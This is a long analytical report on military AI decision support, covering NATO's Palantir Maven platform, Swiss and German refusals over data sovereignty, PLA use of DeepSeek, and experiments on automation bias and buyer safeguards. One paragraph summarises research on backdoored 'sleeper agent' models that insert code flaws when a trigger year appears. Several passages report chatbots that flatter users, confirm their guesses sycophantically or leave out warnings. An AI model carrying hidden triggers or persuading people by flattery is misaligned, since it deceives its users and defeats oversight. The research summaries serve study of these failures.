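AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* puts the team that got the system working at eight people, led by two US Army officers. A team that size can evidently connect a platform in a little over a year, but it could hardly also check what 32 member states put into it.

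### How much smaller members depend on it

NATO owns little more than a small fleet of surveillance aircraft and drones, so most of its intelligence comes from its members, above all the United States. Small members depended on their allies' intelligence long before 2025. No public figures show how much each member now relies on Maven, but this probably varies a lot between a country such as France, which has its own spy satellites, and one with a very small military intelligence service.

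For the second kind of country, the system could be a large improvement. An officer in a Baltic headquarters might, within minutes, see satellite images that her own government could never have collected. But she may not be able to judge them. Allies often share a conclusion without revealing the source. NATO's assistant secretary general for digital matters, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, said in June that data sharing must respect national sovereignty. In practice, each member decides what to put in, and a user can't easily see what the others have left out.

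A shared platform can also make one report look like several. Suppose one member reports an army depot at a walled compound. A second member's staff reads this on Maven, includes it in a national assessment, and sends the assessment back to SHAPE. A language model's summary of the compound would then draw on matching reports from two countries, though only the first had observed the site. This problem, which intelligence officers call circular reporting, long predates AI.

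Allies also have trouble checking one another's sources. In 2005 a US presidential commission found that American claims about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories had rested almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball. German intelligence handled him and gave US analysts almost no direct access. If every entry carried a permanent tag for its original source, software could help with circular reporting by spotting duplicates much faster than an officer could, but it could not have revealed that Curveball was lying.

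Smaller NATO members can use local knowledge to check a system's answers. A border guard who has driven past a compound every week for ten years may know more about it than satellite images show. That knowledge reaches SHAPE only if someone there asks for it before acting, and asking seems like a delay when the system answers instantly.

### The argument over a "kill switch"

In October 2026, Ukraine reported that Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered Ukraine's use of interceptor drones. European officials wondered what other systems an American company could turn off. Palantir replied that NATO's AI system has no "kill switch" (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*).

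Palantir's claim is plausible because a satellite terminal needs a constant connection to the supplier's satellites, whereas software installed on a customer's own computers can keep running without its maker. Anthropic was in the same position with the Pentagon, while Microsoft could cut off an Israeli unit because it ran the service itself. NATO could test the claim by disconnecting a copy of the system from all outside networks for a month and seeing what stops working.

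Even without a switch to turn the system off, Palantir could do damage by withdrawing updates and engineers, either by choice or because Washington ordered it to. The system would look fine at first, but when a NATO member changed the format of one of its data feeds, the connection would fail and nobody would know how to repair it. If the map kept showing the last positions it had received, the loss of support would leave users looking at outdated information. A complete shutdown might be safer, because everyone would know they had to go back to the telephone.

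General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, evidently thinks the system is worth the risk. He said he had "yet to find anything" that could combine such diverse data as flexibly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters story from November 2026. He is a US Air Force general, so dependence on an American supplier presumably worries him less than it does a German minister.

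### Why the Swiss army's staff said no

In June 2024 Louis Mosley, Palantir's head of Europe, approached the chief of the Swiss army, Thomas Süssli, at a security conference in Singapore. He offered a live demonstration and mentioned a tool that measures how ready military units are. Süssli's staff then prepared an internal report of about 20 pages on whether the army could use Palantir's products, and gave it to him in early December.

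Fichter, Meyer and colleagues (2025) made the report public a year later in *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb* ("How persistently Palantir courted Switzerland"). They had filed 59 freedom-of-information requests with federal offices for an investigation by the magazine Republik and the research collective WAV. The army's staff called the software's performance "impressive", but recommended that the army consider alternatives and do without Palantir.

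They worried most about foreign access to data. They wrote that it was unclear who could see what the army shared with Palantir, and that the US government and its intelligence services might be able to read sensitive material. They also expected the software to make the army more dependent on an American supplier, which could mean losing national sovereignty and control over its own data. If only the company's specialists can connect a new database or repair a broken one, the army would have to wait for the company to send them, even in a crisis.

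The staff also had an ethical objection. They could not rule out that the system would unintentionally single out certain people because of statistical correlations. Of their reasons, this one comes closest to the danger of oracle use. A man who phones the same garage as three militia members may just have an old car that needs repairs, and someone has to check that before anyone acts on the pattern.

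Palantir's official position is that a data leak is technically impossible. Switzerland's defence ministry told Republik that the sentence about US access expressed a "precautionary risk assessment", so the staff were describing a possibility, not a known case of access. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can demand data that a US company controls, even if the data are abroad. A company cannot hand over data it does not control, so the risk depends on who runs the servers and whether Palantir's engineers can log in. The army could settle much of this through a contract and a technical inspection, but it would still have to trust every software update.

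Palantir went to court to make Republik publish a counterstatement to its reporting. Kurz (2026) writes in *„Die Republik“ setzt sich gegen Palantir durch* that the commercial court in Zurich found the magazine had presented the facts largely correctly. The Financial Times (2026) reported that Republik won roughly 95 per cent of the case, and SRF's *Palantir akzeptiert Urteil im Streit mit «Republik»* reported that Palantir accepted the ruling. The court was judging the magazine's reporting, so its decision doesn't show whether the software could leak data.

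It is less clear what the army uses instead. An insider told Fichter and colleagues that there were better instruments for the army's situation assessments, which could mean either products on the market or tools the army already has. In 2020 the procurement office had invited Palantir to bid for the army's military intelligence system, then rejected the bid because it failed a mandatory criterion that the office still won't identify. The army is also building its own digital platform, the NDP, to host its applications. The NDP is not known to be a substitute for Palantir's software, but it illustrates the resources that independence requires. The Swiss Federal Audit Office found that running the platform would take considerably more resources than expected.

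The Swiss defence ministry remains open to AI. In *Entwicklung und Nutzung von KI-Systemen im VBS* (2025), its internal auditors, Interne Revision VBS, describe the technology as an opportunity for decision support. By October 2026, journalists had counted five times that the army considered working with Palantir and declined, three of them over control of data. The ministry has made no decision in principle against the company, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss army rejected US tech firm Palantir on five occasions*. The Green Party has proposed banning contracts with foreign providers of such services.

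Switzerland loses less by refusing than most buyers would, because it is neutral and nobody expects it to need 1,000 targets in a day. The staff's advice was probably right for the Swiss army, but it is weak evidence that NATO was wrong. A Polish or Estonian commander might accept some risk of American eavesdropping in return for earlier warning of a Russian attack.

### Europe looks for its own suppliers

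Germany has reached a similar conclusion even though it belongs to NATO. On 28 April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads its military cyber service, confirmed that the armed forces would not use Palantir for their planned cloud and AI project. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* reports that he called it "unthinkable" at present to let industry staff see national data. The objection would apply to any supplier that has to send its own staff, including a German one.

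By November Germany had a shortlist without Palantir on it. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story The Jerusalem Post carried, that none of the candidates would match Palantir but that within a year they should achieve about 80 per cent of what is needed. The German company Helsing unveiled a competing intelligence product, Clarity, the same month. France plans to have its own platform, Arcadia, ready for the field by mid-2027, with several suppliers. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European alternative within two years. *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa* (Biselli and Kurz, 2026), based on a joint investigation across several countries, found that many other governments are also looking for alternatives.

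Whether 80 per cent is enough depends on what the missing 20 per cent includes. A platform that ranks aircraft more slowly than Maven would delay a staff by some minutes, but one that can't show the date of a record would be dangerous, even if it were European. A new product also has faults that nobody has found yet, whereas Central Command has already discovered some of Maven's through their terrible consequences. Germany's army chief, Christian Freuding, has asked who will train the AI systems and whether different platforms will work together, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story. If the platforms don't work together, NATO could end up with several maps of the same battlefield. That would slow everyone down, but if two platforms drew on different sources and gave conflicting information about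 a building, someone would at least have a reason to check it.

### What China's armed forces have asked for

Anyone can download the files of an *open-weight model* and run it without the developer's continuing consent. In June 2024, researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions that they had built on an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Some of the researchers were from the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Reuters reported this that November. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it could not take the files back.

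After DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese military no longer needed to use Meta's models. In October 2025 Reuters reported on hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records, and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Only one mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, told Reuters that such tenders had become more frequent during the year.

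Requests for proposals show what parts of the PLA want. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, based on thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024, describes a force looking for AI to combine data from its sensors and help commanders decide faster. Contract awards are better evidence because the buyer has agreed to pay. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 award notices for AI-related work from the same two years. State-owned defence groups won the most, but private companies and universities also won many. These awards predate DeepSeek's R1, and even a signed contract doesn't prove that a working system reached a unit.

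Laboratory claims need more caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. But 48 hours for 10,000 scenarios is about 17 seconds each. No staff can weigh terrain, forces and timing in 17 seconds, so the human figure can't describe ordinary planning. The system took about five thousandths of a second per scenario, which suggests that conventional simulation software did most of the calculating. The system may still be useful, but the comparison is almost no help in judging the quality of its advice.

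Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, went beyond laboratory research in February 2025 when it unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle for combat support. The unveiling shows that Norinco has a product to sell, but not that the military uses it. Some of the clearest evidence of actual use is medical. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that a PLA hospital had authorised an installation of DeepSeek's R1 model to suggest treatment plans to doctors, with the data kept on local servers.

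Recorded Future, a US threat-intelligence company, judged in *Artificial Eyes* (2025) that the PLA had probably adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. The study described Chinese designs for using language models in intelligence work, to write reports from public sources and extract events from text. The PLA doesn't publish user counts as the Pentagon does, so outsiders can't say how many of these systems its units were using by late 2026. Neither the tenders nor the PLA's silence shows whether China has its own equivalent of Maven.

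### Chinese doubts about the machine

Chinese military writers have expressed many of the same worries as their American counterparts. Bresnick (2024), in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found experts who doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war and complained of a shortage of good military data. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, so it has few records of real combat to test a model against. *Artificial Eyes* found that those enthusiastic about using language models in intelligence were also aware of the models' limits, including their tendency to invent facts. The PLA's official newspaper has argued that AI should support commanders without replacing them, partly because a machine can't take responsibility for a decision.

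The PLA has an unusual reason to ignore this advice. For about a decade its press has complained of the "five incapables", a slogan for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko 2019), by a former US Army attaché in Beijing, documents such self-criticism. Leaders who think this badly of their commanders may consider a model more reliable, and on some questions they could be right. But an officer who can't judge a situation is also less able to notice when the model's assessment is wrong, so the units with the most to gain from its advice would be the worst at checking it.

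Political bias in Chinese models could make the problem worse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but a difference in this direction is unsurprising because Chinese rules require public chatbots to respect official positions. If a planner asked how people in Taiwan would react to a landing, a model trained to treat reunification as popular may predict less resistance than the troops would meet. The PLA could retrain the model on franker material because it has the model's files, but an officer would first have to state in writing that the official position is a poor forecast.

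### What open weights change

The main benefit is security of supply. The table compares three ways of obtaining a model and assumes that the buyer controls the computers in the last two.

| Arrangement | Can the supplier stop it at once? | Can the supplier withhold improvements? | Who might see the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service on the vendor's computers | Yes | Yes | The vendor, unless encryption or the contract prevents it |
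| Vendor's closed model on the buyer's computers | Only through a hidden switch or an expiring licence | Yes | The vendor's engineers, if the buyer lets them in |
| Open-weight model on the buyer's computers | No | Yes, but the buyer can retrain the version it has | The buyer's own staff and contractors |

A downloaded model is also easier to test because it stays the same until its owner changes it. Analysts need six months of grading to rule out very rare errors, and they will never finish if a vendor replaces its model every three months. With a downloaded model, they can complete the test and share the result with an ally who runs the same files. A closed model can be frozen too, but only for as long as the licence lasts.

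Open weights would be of limited benefit to NATO or Switzerland, because both were considering a platform as well as a model. If they replaced the language model inside Maven with a downloaded one, they would no longer depend on the model's developer, but they would still depend on Palantir, whose software connects the databases and draws the map. The Swiss staff objected to the platform company, so open weights would resolve their objections only if the army also built the rest of the system or bought it elsewhere, and hired engineers to run it.

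The PLA also still depends on chip suppliers. Reuters found that PLA-linked researchers were still citing Nvidia processors, including types that US export rules bar from sale to China, although references to Huawei's Chinese-made processors were increasing. Nobody can recall chips that are already installed, but a military that wants to run larger models next year will still need a supplier.

Reading a downloaded model's files also won't reveal what the developer trained it to do. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe computer code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. No supplier can turn off a foreign model that a force has downloaded, but the developer could still have planted hidden behaviour in it. An enemy can also practise against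 the same model, though not against a version that the force has secretly retrained.

Owning the model does not make its answers more accurate. If a database still lists a market as an army depot, a DeepSeek model on a PLA server will repeat the error, just as Claude would on an American one. Ownership does remove one excuse for not checking, because the buyer can run the model as often as it likes, on any secret file, without asking a company's permission or showing it the results. It can then compare a few hundred of the model's descriptions with recent photographs of the places described, though it still has to pay for the photographs and for people to examine them.

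## Do officers defer to the machine?

When an algorithm misidentified an aircraft, US Army cadets at West Point followed its advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) take this as a sign that military education can teach officers to use AI sensibly. Experiments with language models, mostly on civilians, are much less encouraging.

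*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, causes two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a market that the software has labeled a depot. In an *error of omission*, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume the machine has already vetted the answer. Before Minab, staff reportedly expected Maven to flag inconsistent intelligence, which exposed them to errors of omission.

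*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

### The aircraft task

The West Point experiment reused a 2022 task that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, which they could accept or ignore in their final answer.

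The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right about half the time, whatever the description.

Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge and experience of it increased. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They suggest this is because people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

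The curve is plausible, but it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Its upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

### What the cadets did

Kahn and colleagues contacted 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the same task in May 2025 for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

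| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all counted rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Score on AI knowledge, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

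The cadets showed less automation bias than the public and about the same algorithm aversion. The automation bias result rests on 20 wrong changes by cadets, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures for aversion are much harder to trust. If the advice was right in about half the rounds, a rate of 44 per cent of all rounds means cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. According to the paper, the count covers only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 516 rounds counted for cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, which should number roughly 236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets were right from the start, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. Cadets rejected no advice in those rounds, so the real rate of aversion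 is probably much lower, and the two groups may differ after all.

The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making explains the cadets' caution, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives this little support, because a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice once the statistical model accounted for which group they were in. Something else about the cadets could explain their caution, such as how seriously they took a military exercise. The public had also done the task three years before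 the cadets, in the year ChatGPT came out, and most of them were not American.

Cadets did pay attention to how the adviser was described, changing their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as "extensively" tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. (The paper's tables give overall rates of changing answers about twice as high as its text does, with a similar gap between the groups.) Paying attention to the description is a good habit if it is true, but in the experiment it had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An officer who reads "tested" on a vendor's product may likewise learn nothing about whether its advice is right.

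The adviser in the experiment gave a one-line verdict, with no explanation and no chance to ask questions. It was not a chatbot, although Defense One (2026) described the cadets as less likely to trust a mistaken chatbot. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the algorithm had failed to mention.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

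*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger military study published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, found the opposite problem. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of an AI system used in targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's output reduced the aversion.

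This is better evidence about targeting than the aircraft task, because the participants were serving personnel and the screen resembled a real one. It weakens the claim that soldiers always defer to a machine. But an officer who rejects a strike that would kill many civilians may be objecting to the deaths rather than distrusting the software. Explanations that lead officers to accept more recommendations are useful only if most of the additional ones are right.

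### When a language model gives the wrong answer

In March 2026, a Defense One article carried by Washington Technology warned that language models could weaken the US military's ability to tell fact from fiction. It cited studies from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and Princeton, but neither study tested soldiers.

In the Wharton study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80 per cent of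 the time.

The article's claim that users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong goes beyond the results. In the first experiment, nobody told participants which answers were wrong, and access to the chatbot raised their confidence by about 12 percentage points.

Military training probably explains only a small part of the gap between 80 per cent for these chatbot users and 8 per cent for the cadets. Cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and they had a guide to the aircraft in front of them. The Wharton participants could open the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle, and those who opened it were presumably the ones who wanted help. An officer who begins the morning with a ranked list of targets on the screen is more like the chatbot users than the cadets.

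A chatbot can also mislead by agreeing. In the Princeton study *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might then see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Only 6 per cent of those using an ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw random examples that obeyed it. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence.

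Their mathematics shows that this can happen even to a perfectly rational person. Let *d*₀ be what the users know at first, *d*₁ the chatbot's example and *h* any possible rule. If the chatbot picks examples that fit whatever rule each user proposes, then on average

E[p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = p(*h* | *d*₀)

Users' average belief in each rule does not change after they see the example, so as a group they learn nothing. But each user treats the example as new evidence and becomes more confident in their own guess. The same could happen to an officer who suspects a depot and asks a model for signs of one.

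An intelligence staff must sometimes report that it does not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people obscure questions about films, choosing ones that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In their first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, and people with access to it only 6 per cent. In another, access cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared on the screen without being requested.

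The experiment shows what happens when a model fails, but it exaggerates how often a good model is wrong, because the researchers wanted questions on which deferring to the AI was a mistake. Some newer models got most of those questions right.

### Why people skip the check

Accepting an answer takes a second, but checking it may take an hour and usually confirms it, so a person with other work waiting has a reason to skip the check every time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of aviation, medical and military studies, which found that people skip independent checks most often when their attention is overloaded.

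Shaw and Nave tested time pressure by giving some people 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people working without the chatbot, the share of correct answers fell from 47 to 33 per cent. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72 per cent) as without it (75 per cent), possibly because deference was already so high. Under the time limit, regular users of the chatbot solved 12 per cent of the puzzles on which it was wrong.

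A fluent explanation makes a check seem unnecessary. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with a model was much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. The researchers had told the model to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could, so these results show what a model can do rather than what it normally does.

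Models also leave out warnings when a user wants practical advice. Okumura showed four models business statistics that did not prove cause and effect. At least 92 per cent of their answers included a warning about this when the request was for academic scrutiny, compared with 7 to 18 per cent when it was for practical advice. "What should we do about this compound?" is also a practical request, though the figures might differ for military questions.

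### Remedies that researchers have tested

Deciding before seeing the model's advice takes little effort, and *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier research in which it reduced overreliance. It makes people form a view that the advice can then contradict. It works less well if that view and the advice both come from one old record.

Earlier studies also support making AI recommendations easy to check. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone, but in other studies they increased it. An officer can check a target recommendation against a dated photograph shown beside it in a minute, while three paragraphs of reasoning take longer to read and may make the recommendation more convincing without helping the officer check it.

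Feedback helps a lot when it is available. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who learned the right answer after each conversation came to follow a reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and the reliable one did no better. When Shaw and Nave combined feedback with small payments for correct answers, the share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent, which is still less than half. Payments without feedback had less effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' study. People asked the AI for help slightly less often and got somewhat more answers right, but they still rarely said "I don't know".

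Questioning the model again can also help. When Okumura asked the models to reconsider their advice in terms of cause and effect, they supplied the missing warnings in 71 to 100 per cent of cases, so they evidently could provide the information but had to be asked for it.

Using a second AI to check the first is less promising. Liu and Gao asked language models to inspect code for security flaws and gave them notes from another tool, some of which were false. The models often investigated false alarms and dismissed them, but they tended to believe false assurances that the code was safe, which cut their detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Telling the models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step raised accuracy by 12 points for one model and by a smaller, uncertain amount for another. An AI reviewing target files might similarly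 accept a false statement that a building has no civilian use.

### How many errors get through

A simple formula shows why review time matters so much:

expected uncaught errors = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them (2 per cent) are wrong. The values of c below are illustrative, because nobody has published measurements for a real targeting staff.

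| Review time per recommendation | Share of errors caught (c) | Uncaught errors | Total reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.90 | 2 | 500 |
| 10 minutes | 0.70 | 6 | 167 |
| 3 minutes | 0.40 | 12 | 50 |
| 30 seconds | 0.10 | 18 | 8 |

The danger grows when the software produces more recommendations and the staff stays the same size. With 10,000 recommendations and the same 500 hours, reviewers have three minutes for each one. If 1 in 50 recommendations is wrong and reviewers miss 60% of the errors at that pace, they would miss 120. A tenfold increase in recommendations would therefore raise the number of uncaught errors 60-fold, from two to 120. To bring it back down to two, the system's error rate would have to fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,000.

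A more accurate model can make reviewers careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In one example, halving the error rate to 1 per cent while cutting review time from 30 minutes to 10 leaves three uncaught errors instead of two.

The formula treats all errors as equally easy to catch, but some are harder. If five of the 20 errors come from stale records that nothing in the file contradicts, a 30-minute review that catches 90 per cent of the other 15 still misses 6.5 on average. Even with unlimited time, a reviewer using the same file would miss those five. The formula also leaves out errors of omission, because a launcher the system failed to detect is not among its recommendations.

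### What a laboratory leaves out

Cadets worked alone and judged aircraft for about 12 minutes, whereas a targeting staff works as a group for weeks. It is unclear whether that helps. Several reviewers may catch more mistakes than one, or each may assume that another has already checked. A junior analyst may also doubt a recommendation but stay silent because a general wants the list by noon.

In the aircraft task the advice was wrong about half the time, so a careful participant had many chances to find an error. Errors would be rare in a good operational system, and a short test like the Air Force's DASH trials cannot show whether reviewers would keep checking after hundreds of correct recommendations. The researchers also told participants the right answer after each practice round. Nobody does this for a staff after each strike, so reviewers might never learn that a recommendation was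 bad.

Some failures have little to do with an individual's trust in machines. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data to save time, which could have happened even if every officer on their staff had trusted the system only as much as it deserved.

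Officers with 20 years of service might be warier of AI than cadets, or more used to delegating. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with more senior officers and testing whole teams. The Pentagon could learn more from the people who already use its systems, but Washington Technology found little evidence that it was monitoring how AI affects their judgement. A former senior military official said that, given the urgency of deployment, "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

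## Safeguards proposed for buyers

The law of war obliges commanders to verify their targets, but no US statute appears to require them to check a model's answer against outside evidence before acting on it. Since the Iran war, members of Congress have drafted rules that come closer to such a requirement, and officers and researchers have suggested other safeguards. Most of these would cost little compared with the systems they would govern, but several would not have protected the school in Minab.

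### What is already law or policy

Congress sets much of US military policy through a yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). On AI, the act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deals mainly with protecting models from attack. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's study of how the services buy AI, lists the threats that the act's security policy must cover. They include tampering, data leaks and prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, but not outdated records that nobody has tampered with.

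Another provision of the act, which could do more, gave the Pentagon until June 2026 to set up a team to write department-wide standards for models' performance and testing. The team could meet much of the criticism by requiring a trial for each intended use, with real officers and realistic files, but the act leaves that decision to the team. The act also creates "sandboxes" for trying out AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and a committee to plan for much more capable systems, according to Lawfare.

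The Pentagon's best-known rule on AI in war is Directive 3000.09, a 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive hardly affects Maven, because Maven gives recommendations to people. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. In June, NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

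The House bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the Pentagon's rules to software such as Maven. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Pentagon a year to write rules for AI that influences decisions about using force, including AI used for operational planning, target development and matching weapons to targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The rules would cover approval, testing, training and audit records, but the Pentagon would decide how strict to make them.

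The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more specific. Liang reports that it would require operators to be able to supervise and stop AI systems. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and testers would check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts.

Neither version is law. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill on 14 July, partly over the Iran war, according to MeriTalk. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, with an unrelated measure on voter eligibility attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the two versions in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, and the two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a text by early December.

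| Rule | Standing in early December 2026 | What it asks of software that proposes targets |
|---|---|---|
| NDAA for fiscal 2026 | Law | Security measures, plus performance standards that a Pentagon team has to write |
| NDAA for fiscal 2027, House bill | Through the House only | Whatever rules the Pentagon writes within a year |
| NDAA for fiscal 2027, Senate committee bill | Stalled in the Senate | Records of target selection, realistic tests and operator control, if the Pentagon counts it as a covered system |
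| Directive 3000.09 | Policy, under revision | Very little, unless it is part of a weapon |
| JSP 936 (Britain) | Policy since November 2024 | Risk assessment and assurance throughout its life |
| NATO principles of responsible use | Agreed in 2021 | Lawful, traceable and reliable use |

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers defence AI in general, including decision support. It also makes named senior officers responsible for applying it. NATO's principles are much shorter and leave each member to put them into practice. Both are general frameworks, and neither specifies how recent a photograph of a target must be. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not set such a requirement for them either.

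### Before purchase

A buyer could refuse to deploy a model until it passes a test on the job it will do. Showing that serious errors affect fewer than one target summary in 1,000 takes analysts about 1,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $100,000, while the Army's first Maven contract was worth up to $480 million. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the error at Minab. But a trial in which officers used Maven on files with planted outdated records would probably have shown that staff expected the software to catch contradictions and that it didn't.

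Testers need files that the vendor has never seen, because a model trained on the answers will score well whatever its real ability. Courtney notes that the Pentagon's testing manual already requires this. The manual does not specify how much evidence is enough, so each service sets its own threshold and none has to accept another's results. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy would run a completely separate evaluation.

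Courtney proposes a tiered certification that all the services would recognise. A model that summarises target files would presumably need a more demanding test than one that drafts memos. The scheme would save a lot of repeated work and let the Pentagon use its few testers where mistakes are most dangerous.

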